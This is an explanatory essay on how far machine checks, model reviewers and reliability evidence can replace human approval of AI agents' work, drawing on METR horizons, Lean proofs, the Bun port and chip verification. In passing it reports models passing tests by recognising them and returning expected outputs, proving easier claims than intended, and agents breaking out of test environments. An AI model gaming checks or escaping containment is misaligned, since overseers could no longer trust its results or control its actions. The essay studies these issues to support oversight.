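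METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a test that a program can apply. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. More reliable execution would not fix this, because a model can carry out every step of a bad design without error.

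The writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do at work. In September 2026, he read OpenAI's data on its own research tasks as showing that the 80% horizon had stayed near 15 minutes, about a twelfth of METR's estimate for Mythos. In a November article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

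METR's own findings about messy tasks make the direction of this gap plausible, but its size is less certain. The two figures come from different models and tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, and its staff chose which jobs to give the agents. If staff chose harder jobs as the agents improved, the success rate could have stayed flat.

A hospital shouldn't rely on either figure. It could instead test its agent on 300 past staffing problems without using the rotas. Finding no failures would rule out only failure rates above about 1%, as with Utah's first 250 patients, and the hospital would still need a reliable way to tell which rotas were faulty.

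## Whether machine checks can replace human checks

A short program can find many faulty rotas by itself. Suppose that on each of seven days, each of 20 nurses works an early, late or night shift or has the day off. That allows 4¹⁴⁰ possible rotas, a number with 85 digits, so finding a good one may take a long search. Checking one is much easier. The program compares each nurse's shift with the next day's, to make sure nobody goes straight from a night shift to an early one, and counts the nurses on each of the 21 shifts. These 141 checks take a computer a fraction of a second.

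NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has evidence, such as a finished rota, that a program can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are far harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it. A program can quickly confirm that a rota obeys the rules, but confirming that no other rota would do better may take as long as the original search. A program also cannot check whether a rota is fair until someone has written down what "fair" means.

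Machine checks differ mainly in how many cases they cover. The table lists four kinds, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The result meets a precisely written requirement in every case | Whether the requirement and its assumptions express what they wanted |
| Simulation | A computer model of the result behaves acceptably in the scenarios somebody ran | Whether the model resembles reality and the scenarios are the important ones |
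| Test suite | The finished program gives the expected output for chosen inputs | Whether the expected outputs are right, and what happens with other inputs |
| Second AI model | The reviewing model found no serious fault | Whether it would have noticed one |

A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, a thousand random tests have a 90% chance of missing it. A formal proof covers every input because it follows from the circuit's structure.

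Simulation should not always rank above testing. A simulated emergency department can run through thousands of nights that would be too risky to try in a real hospital, but if its designers assumed that patients arrive at a steady rate, it will not predict the crowd after a football match.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes both a statement and its proof, and a program checks that every step follows by fixed rules. The author must mark any gap with the word "sorry". In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues treat formal proof as a remedy for language models' unreliability in mathematics. A model can make thousands of wrong attempts at little risk, because Lean rejects them.

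In February, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to establish without expert review whether its model's attempts at ten research-level problems were correct. In August, the company published ten results on old open problems with Lean proofs, and Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", the placeholder Lean uses for a missing proof. OpenAI's staff had helped to formalise the proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

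A Lean proof can be correct even if the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula copied from paper can mean something different. An author can also write conditions that nothing satisfies, which makes the theorem true but applicable to nothing. Someone who knows the field therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, though this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

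OpenAI's figures for one problem suggest that formally checking a solution can take much less time than producing it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, and 17 hours formalising and verifying it. However, Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians working on the problem accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied this, and a proof checker cannot determine who is right.

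A proof checker also cannot determine whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found published solutions that the person who maintains the problem list had missed.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

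On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. Readers had to check the arguments for the rest themselves or trust the model.

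A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had broken the central argument of one, and the other two relied on the same faulty construction. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the company revised another 14, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to updating a citation. Lean would have rejected the sign error if someone had formalised that step. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts.

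Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an error rate, because nobody could have read the rest in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that Lean has not verified, Infobae reports. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted did not endorse the findings when they came out. Lean has verified the logic of a large minority of the results, but the others still depend on expert reading.

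That reading may be slow. A mathematician writing in Information Age says a senior colleague looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. Lean does not check whether a proof is readable. This may not matter to an engineer who only needs the answer, but mathematicians also want to learn methods they can use elsewhere.

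### What Bun's tests established

Most software has no complete formal specification, so programmers rely on tests. Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, is a well-documented example of how much they can rely on them. It was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to move it in 11 days in May to Rust, whose compiler rejects code with many kinds of memory error. He estimates that the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account also advertises Claude.

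The work went like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote up the rules.
2. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 files.
3. Up to about 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code, two reviewed it and another applied corrections.
4. The agents fixed the compiler's errors, then the failing tests.
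5. When every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program himself and merged the new code.

The suite contained about 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run on both versions, and the old program in effect supplied the correct answers. This was a very large mapping task, the kind of job where machine checks should work best.

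Even so, the team later found 19 faults that the port had introduced. In one case, the Zig code performed an action inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. The Rust equivalent looked almost the same and worked correctly in the test version, but Rust removes such lines from the version that users receive, so the action no longer happened there. In another, a temporary number left in the code lowered the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

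The old version also shows how much the tests could miss, since its developers relied on the same suite and it still contained at least 128 bugs that the new version fixes. The team was already using fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software unusual inputs to find crashes. After the port, the team extended this to all of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. After 100 billion runs, the parser fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review. Fuzzing can test inputs that nobody thought of, but it cannot detect a wrong answer that looks normal unless someone gives it a rule for doing so.

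Rust's compiler gives a stronger guarantee, but only that certain memory errors cannot happen on any input in code that follows its safe rules. About 4% of the new code was in blocks marked "unsafe", partly because Bun still uses libraries in other languages. In those blocks, the programmer has to uphold the rules. Changelog's *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) lists 36 security issues that the team fixed in the week of the merge, without indicating whether the port caused them.

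The new version has also worked in practice. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has used it since June. Willison (2026), an independent developer, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed program. Prisma, a database software company, found that the new version behaved better than the old release under the conditions that mattered to the company, but still wanted people to audit the unsafe code and review the translation in manageable pieces.

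Sumner read a lot of the code but could not check a million new lines one by one, so he mostly looked for recurring faults and changed the instructions that produced them. For example, when agents began to justify workarounds with long comments, he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. As a human on the loop, he oversaw the writing of individual lines without approving each one, but he was in the loop for the decision to merge.

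### Chips that cannot be patched

A single bug in a chip can cause months of delay and cost millions of dollars, because the company can't fix it with an update, as it could with software, and has to manufacture the chip again. Rajendiran (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Future of Chip Design*, reports on a June panel of six people from companies that make chip-design software. None argued that AI systems would soon take a design all the way to manufacturing on their own, and most wanted engineers to keep reviewing and approving critical decisions. Their caution is somewhat more credible because some of their companies sell AI agents for this work.

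Chip designers already use formal verification, in which software tries to prove that a design obeys a rule for every possible input. If the rule fails, the software produces a counterexample, a sequence of signals that breaks it. Somebody has to write the rules, which engineers call assertions. *Saarthi* (Kumar, Gadde and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the chipmaker Infineon that has language models write them. One model turns an engineer's specification into a plan, others write and criticise the assertions, and a conventional tool tries to prove them. If the models cannot settle on an assertion after five rounds, a person supplies it.

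Saarthi's reported overall efficacy is about 40%. On a small processor core called RV32I, three attempts with GPT-4o proved 50%, 55% and 70% of the assertions. Coverage, roughly the share of the design that the assertions examine, was 80–82%. A failed assertion may mean that either the design or the assertion is wrong, and somebody has to find out which.

An AI system can prove every assertion it writes and still check very little of the design. Saarthi's proof rate on one attempt at a controller was 100%, but it had written only one assertion, which covered 9.4% of the design. Some of the models' other assertions passed "vacuously", meaning that the situation they applied to never arose. Similarly, a rule that every night-time ambulance patient gets a bed within ten minutes holds if no ambulance comes at night.

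An assertion can misstate the specification. *Saarthi for AGI* (Kumar, Gadde and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later version of Saarthi, logs a mistake in which the specification required a response within two clock cycles but the assertion allowed three. A design that always took three cycles could meet the assertion's time limit and still break the specification.

This later study also compared an engineer's help with extra automatic rounds. The table gives the coverage reached with GPT-5.

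| Design | One automatic run | Repeated automatic rounds | Automatic run plus an engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | 93% | 88% (three rounds) | 95% |
| Automotive component | 81% | 73% (five rounds) | 86% |
| Memory scheduler | 50% | 55% (five rounds) | 62% |
| AXI4-Lite connection | 44% | 49% (five rounds) | 67% |
| CIC decimator (a signal filter) | 73% | 64% (five rounds) | 92% |
| Floating-point multiplier | 65% | 82% (five rounds) | 93% |

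Some of the repeated rounds started from separate runs, so small differences mean little. But the engineer's guidance worked better than repetition on all six designs. On the decimator, the agents increased the number of assertions from 53 to 203 over five rounds, while coverage fell.

Newer models would probably need less help. However, the memory scheduler had only a few lines of specification, and even a better model could not prove that a design met requirements nobody had written. The engineers' help seems to have been valuable partly because they could explain what the specification meant. Even with their help, none of the six designs reached full coverage with GPT-5, which is a good reason for a company to keep requiring human approval before an expensive manufacturing run.

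### When the check is wrong

A machine check can reject good work. OpenAI's audit of a 500-problem version of SWE-bench, for example, found faulty tests that could reject correct fixes for at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the total. FrontierMath also needed many corrections, although its problems were designed to have answers a program could check. If specialists make this many mistakes in tests that the whole field watches, a hospital should expect some in the rules its own staff write.

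Accepting bad work is usually more dangerous than rejecting good work, and the risk depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If half of the agent's attempts are correct, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If only one attempt in 100 is correct, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. A check that works well on routine jobs may therefore be unreliable on very hard ones. An agent that can retry until an answer passes will almost certainly get one accepted, but the retries don't make that answer more likely to be right.

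Models also sometimes pass a machine check without doing the task, for example by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs. Developers can make this harder by hiding some tests and preventing the agent from changing the others. Having people inspect a sample of the passes also helps, since a successful shortcut will not appear among the failures. Formal proof has a similar weakness when the same model writes both the statement and the proof, because the model can state and prove something easier than the intended claim.

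### Models that review other models

A second model can review things that no test covers, such as whether a plan makes sense. In the Bun port, the reviewing copies of Claude saw each change without the reasoning behind it and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. They found real faults. In one case, new code that compiled and looked plausible handed a block of memory to a library that would close it later, but Rust released the memory immediately. The library would have kept using the memory and then released it a second time.

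This shows that one copy of a model can catch another copy's mistakes, but not what share it catches. The 19 later faults got past the tests and two reviewers. Sumner says most of them came from code that looks identical in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Such code could easily mislead the translating copy and the reviewing copies in the same way, though it might mislead a person too.

Shared mistakes greatly reduce the value of a second reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults independently, only 4% of faults will get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 20% will. A hospital could measure this by planting 100 faults in old rotas. If each reviewer misses 20 and only about four of those are the same, the second reviewer is well worth having. If 15 are the same, the second adds little, and a different model or an ordinary program might catch more.

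A different model can also disagree without being right. The mathematician in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's prominent new results, and the model called the work "a serious hallucination". A complete Lean proof could settle whether that criticism was right without relying on either model. Even accurate criticism needs weighing. In the shadow evaluations, the automated reviewer found many of the right objections but buried the fatal ones among minor complaints. For now, model reviewers are best used as an extra filter, especially where nobody has written a stronger check.

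### From verification to validation

Machine checks have replaced human verification most in mathematics, where a reader who trusts Lean can concentrate on the theorem's statement. Software teams with a good test suite can automate much of their routine checking, but someone still has to look for what the tests miss. Chip designers have more reason to keep verifying, because a fault in a part of the design that the checks don't cover is so expensive. In all three fields, as with the critics in LLM-Modulo, the guarantee is limited by the quality of the requirements people wrote.

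Easier verification can also give people more to validate. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his area, and only seven seemed relevant to him. Infobae reports that another mathematician found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which filled about 40 pages. At one hour per manuscript, a full-time reader would need 18 weeks to get through the collection, even if Lean had already verified every proof.

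The hospital could have a program enforce every staffing rule that people can write down, instead of asking the charge nurse to check them. She could then look for rotas that pass every rule but she would still refuse, perhaps because the only two nurses in resuscitation both started last week. Each one she finds points to a rule that nobody had thought to write.

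## How long human oversight is likely to be needed

Each rule the charge nurse writes down leaves her less to check for, and the hospital might eventually stop asking her to approve rotas. That would be sensible only if the agent were reliable enough, someone had shown that it was, and the hospital and its regulators had acted on the evidence. These steps can be years apart, and organisations sometimes act before anyone has shown that an agent is reliable.

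### How fast time horizons are growing

The usual evidence on when agents will be reliable enough is the growth of METR's time horizons. People quote doubling times of 89 days, about four months and about seven months, at which horizons would grow about 17-fold, eightfold and threefold in a year, respectively.

All three figures come from much the same data. In January 2026, METR (2026) fitted a trend to the leading models since 2019 and got a doubling time of 196 days, which it rounds to seven months. Starting the trend in 2023 gave 131 days, and starting it in 2024 gave 89. Growth therefore seems to have sped up, but the 89-day figure is based on the shortest period and the fewest models. The four-month figure is partly a judgement. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) looked at the same trends and the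 newest models. Kokotajlo settled on four months as the current doubling time, and Lifland on four and a half.

Some of the apparent speed-up comes from a change of tasks. METR had just enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. On the new set, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old set and 89 on the new one. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the other 26.

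### From 14 minutes to eight hours

Claude Mythos Preview had a 16-hour horizon at 50% success in March 2026. If it failed at a constant rate, its horizon at 99% success would be 14 minutes. An eight-hour job is about 34 times as long, so agents' horizons would need to double about five times before they could do it with 99% reliability. That would take about 20 months, until November 2027, if horizons double every four months, or 36 months, until March 2029, if they double every seven.

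The other two curves that fit METR's estimates for Mythos imply a longer wait.

| 99% horizon in March 2026 | Doublings to reach eight hours | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes (constant rate) | 5.1 | 15 months | 20 months | 36 months |
| 4 minutes (log-logistic) | 6.9 | 20 months | 28 months | 48 months |
| 2 minutes (Weibull) | 7.9 | 23 months | 32 months | 55 months |

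These dates, from mid-2027 to late 2030, illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast. The first row assumes a constant failure rate, which the evidence no longer favours. Every row assumes that the trend continues and is the same at 99% success as at 50%, and that the job is as well specified as METR's tasks.

Errors in the starting horizon matter less than errors in the doubling time, which affect every doubling. METR (2026), in a March post on its methods, says the horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, mostly because of which tasks happen to be in the set. Halving the starting horizon adds only one doubling. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss in which allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length moved the 80% horizon by a factor of about ten. An error that large would shift the date by 3.3 doublings, or 13 months if each doubling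 takes four months.

The assumption about 99% success is less well supported. METR notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which tested 15 models on two benchmarks, found that 24 months of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Models much more accurate than their predecessors still gave different results from one run to the next, did worse when the instructions were reworded, and were often poor at predicting when they were likely to succeed.

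OpenAI's internal figures suggest how both findings could be right. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The October agents therefore did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had on the shorter ones, so the task length they could manage at the same modest success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Yet Naam's figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* suggest much slower growth at 80% success. Agents may be improving faster at occasionally completing hard jobs than at completing easy ones every time, and a hospital that wants to stop approving rotas needs the easy ones done every time.

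Progress also varies by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software was doubling about 0.6 times a year. At that rate, five doublings take more than eight years. METR found no field where horizons were clearly growing slower than exponentially, but it expected them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

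Jobs that call for judgement may lag further. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in a test included in METR's November update.

The eight hours must also be converted to METR's scale, which is based on how long a task takes people who are new to a project, such as a freelancer in the first week. If a newcomer would take three times as long as the charge nurse to plan a month's rotas, her eight-hour job counts as 24 hours on that scale. This adds 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling.

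### What the forecasts are about

Forecasters have mostly asked when AI will automate research or professional work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave the most discussed recent answer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November. They now think an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks they have moved in the right direction but somewhat too far. The experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* are at the other extreme.

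| Source | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own target | An automated AI researcher, the step after its "research intern" | By March 2028 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 |
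| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work better than top experts | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI can fully automate AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Different definitions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, since a system could transform AI research long before it could do every lawyer's job. But the fourth and last rows describe fairly similar systems, and their dates still differ by more than two decades. The experts also answered before METR published its report.

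That report, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, was the biggest reason for the November revision. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. Such a large surprise is a good reason to revise the forecast and also to distrust the model that produced the old one.

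They checked the new forecast with several simpler methods. Extrapolating the recent growth in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which research to pursue) gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its work Claude leads give late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work give mid-2028. Most of these methods extrapolate a recent surge, much of it at one company, so their agreement is weaker support for the forecast than it appears. If the surge is temporary or partly a measurement error, several of the methods will be wrong together.

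Anthropic's redactions make this hard for outsiders to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the more alarmed, also wants far more concrete evidence. According to Infobae, METR warns that its index may overstate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

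Forecasts can also move because forecasters change how capable they think a system must be. In April, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated software engineer would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later called the reliance on horizons a huge weakness, because it was unclear which horizon such a system would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

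None of these is a forecast of when oversight will end. A company could prefer AI researchers to human ones and still have people decide which experiments the AI researchers may run and which models it releases. Lifland and colleagues, who expect such systems soonest, also think companies are not on track to make them pursue the goals their developers intend, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If they are right, people will be least able to keep up with AI research when mistakes in it could do the most harm. An early date in the table would then be a reason to build better oversight quickly rather than to plan for removing it.

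### What it takes to show reliability

Suppose the hospital's agent has become good enough in 2028. The hospital still has to find that out. If the agent fails on each job with probability p, the chance that it does n jobs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital wants a run so long that an agent with an unacceptable failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing it. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this takes about

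n = 3/p

jobs. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 independent jobs without a single failure. If there is one failure, it needs about 4,700.

How long that takes depends on how often the job comes up.

| Job | How often | Time to see 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one nurse's assignment | 1,000 a month | 3 months |
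| Planning a day's staffing | Once a day | 8 years |
| Writing a weekly rota | Once a week | 58 years |

The hospital can speed this up by testing the agent on old records or by sharing results with other hospitals that use the same system. Both help, but old records cannot show how staff would have responded to a rota they never worked, and results from a hospital with a quieter emergency department may not apply.

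Somebody also has to decide whether each job succeeded. If a job that would have taken a person eight hours takes one hour to check, one reviewer needs about a year and a half to check 3,000 jobs. Any failure she misses gets recorded as a success, so if she catches only half of all failures, the hospital needs 6,000 jobs with no recorded failures to support the same claim. If she catches 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, it needs about 22,000.

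The jobs must also be independent, and an agent's repeated runs at one task tend to end the same way. Zhao reports an analysis in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. If a developer ran 500 test tasks six times each and every set were unanimous, the 3,000 runs would count as only 500 trials, and a perfect score would show only that failures are rarer than about 1 in 167. The same problem arises if every test uses the same wording, since *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that rewording a request can change the result.

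Long and varied jobs make all of this harder. The results of 3,000 research projects are weaker evidence about the next one than the results of 3,000 nearly identical assignment changes, because the next project may fail in a way that none of the others could have. A rare event such as a motorway crash may not occur while the hospital is collecting its data. The hospital can simulate one, but it must then rely on the simulation being accurate.

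Developers also release new models before anyone has finished testing the previous ones. METR added three new Claude models to its chart between December 2025 and May 2026, and had not yet published a horizon for a fourth, Claude Opus 4.7. One of its evaluations involves about 1,000 runs and takes at least one to two weeks. A hospital that switched to each new model would barely finish collecting evidence about one before it had to start again, even for a job that comes up 1,000 times a month. A better model will usually be safer, but it can fail in new ways that the old model's record cannot rule out.

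A hospital could keep an older model for longer and accept somewhat worse rotas in return for a known failure rate. It could also rely on parts of the system that do not change with the model, such as a simple program that blocks every rota that leaves fewer than two nurses in resuscitation. The hospital would then not have to measure how often each new model proposes such a rota. It would need to show once that the program works and that the agent cannot bypass it. Both need testing because agents broke out of their test environments in 2026.

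### How long institutions take to act

Past cases of automation give some idea of what happens once a machine can do part of a person's job, though none closely resembles AI agents.

A forecast about one task can be a poor guide to the future of a whole job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Software did become good at finding particular abnormalities in images, but radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, compare it with earlier ones and discuss the findings with other doctors.

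Breast screening is a better test, because the task is narrow and researchers measured the result. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, which began in 2021, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores, and only one read the rest. In the first results, published in 2023 and covering about 80,000 women, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and screening found at least as many cancers. The researchers then had to follow the women for two years to learn how many cancers the screening had missed.

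The trial supports removing one of two human readers in most cases, but it did not test removing both. It also shows that good evidence takes a long time to gather, even for a short, uniform task with a clear outcome and for a system much simpler than an agent.

Large jets used to carry a flight engineer, who monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Boeing designed the 737, which entered service in 1968, for two pilots. But pilots' unions wanted a third crew member, and some American airlines carried one until the early 1980s. In 1981, a presidential task force concluded that two-pilot crews were safe, and the new long-range jets of that decade had no flight engineer. The delay of about 13 years had as much to do with jobs and trust as with engineering. Automation replaced the engineer, but airlines still fly with two pilots in charge of the flight.

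IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Yet in 2005, two amateurs using three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with computers of their own. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to consult and when to doubt it. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little in ordinary play. A person can therefore improve on a machine that already beats them, at least for some years. But chess probably shows how quickly a human contribution can fade under ideal conditions, because programs get a clear result after every game, losing harms nobody, and no unions or regulators slowed the change.

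Institutions can also end oversight too early. The software company that He and colleagues studied let human review decline without first showing that the unreviewed changes were safe, and many users of Claude Code turn off its permission prompts. People who skip a check notice the time saved immediately, but the harm from a missed fault may appear months later or fall on somebody else. If nobody requires proof of safety, oversight is therefore likely to end before agents are reliable enough to work without it. It may also continue after it stops being useful if the law requires it, as EU law will for high-risk systems from December 2027.

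### Which approvals are likely to go first

One way to decide whether an approval is still worth having is to compare what it costs with the harm it prevents. Let p be the agent's failure rate, c the share of failures the reviewer catches, L the cost of a failure and r the cost of a review. The review pays for itself if p × c × L is greater than r, or in other words if

L > r / (p × c).

Suppose a review takes the charge nurse a few minutes, costs $2 and catches half of all failures.

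| Failure rate the hospital has shown | Clean jobs needed to show it | Approval is worthwhile if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $4,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $40,000 |

As evidence builds up, human approval stops being worthwhile first for actions where a mistake would cost little, and later for those where it would cost more. The hospital should use the failure rate its evidence supports, even if it believes the real one is lower. It should not apply the threshold in the last row to an agent that has done only 300 jobs, however impressive its maker's benchmark results are. The hospital also should not treat money as a full measure of harm, since patients might reasonably want a person to consider some decisions even when the calculation doesn't justify it.

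Jobs that are well specified, easy to reverse and easy to check do well on every part of this calculation. A precise specification lets a program catch failures before they take effect, which lowers p. If people can reverse a mistake within minutes, L is small. If results are easy to check, the hospital can collect its 3,000 clean jobs in months. So the agent should be able to query records and draft rotas without asking, because a draft harms nobody. Next, it could swap two equally qualified nurses on a quiet afternoon, within the written rules, while the charge nurse keeps the power to swap them back. Software teams already do something similar with small, well-tested changes that they can undo.

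Human approval will last longer for actions that are well specified but hard to undo, such as sending a chip design to the factory. A company can check the design thoroughly by machine and still want an engineer to sign it off, because an hour of her time costs very little compared with a faulty production run. The same goes for moving the only experienced nurse out of resuscitation. At $2 a review, the hospital should keep asking for approval even if such moves go wrong only once in 10,000 times, because a patient could die.

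Research projects and other long, open-ended jobs will also keep some form of human approval for years, but probably at a few points instead of at every step. A person might approve the question and the budget at the start, then review the work when the agent proposes a change of direction, which is where the agents in the shadow evaluations went wrong. If time horizons keep doubling every few months, the time between approvals could grow from hours to weeks.

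The choice between Plan A and Plan B is likely to need human oversight the longest. The hospital could watch an agent make 3,000 such choices and still not know its failure rate, because patients with minor complaints and seriously ill patients would disagree about which choices were failures.
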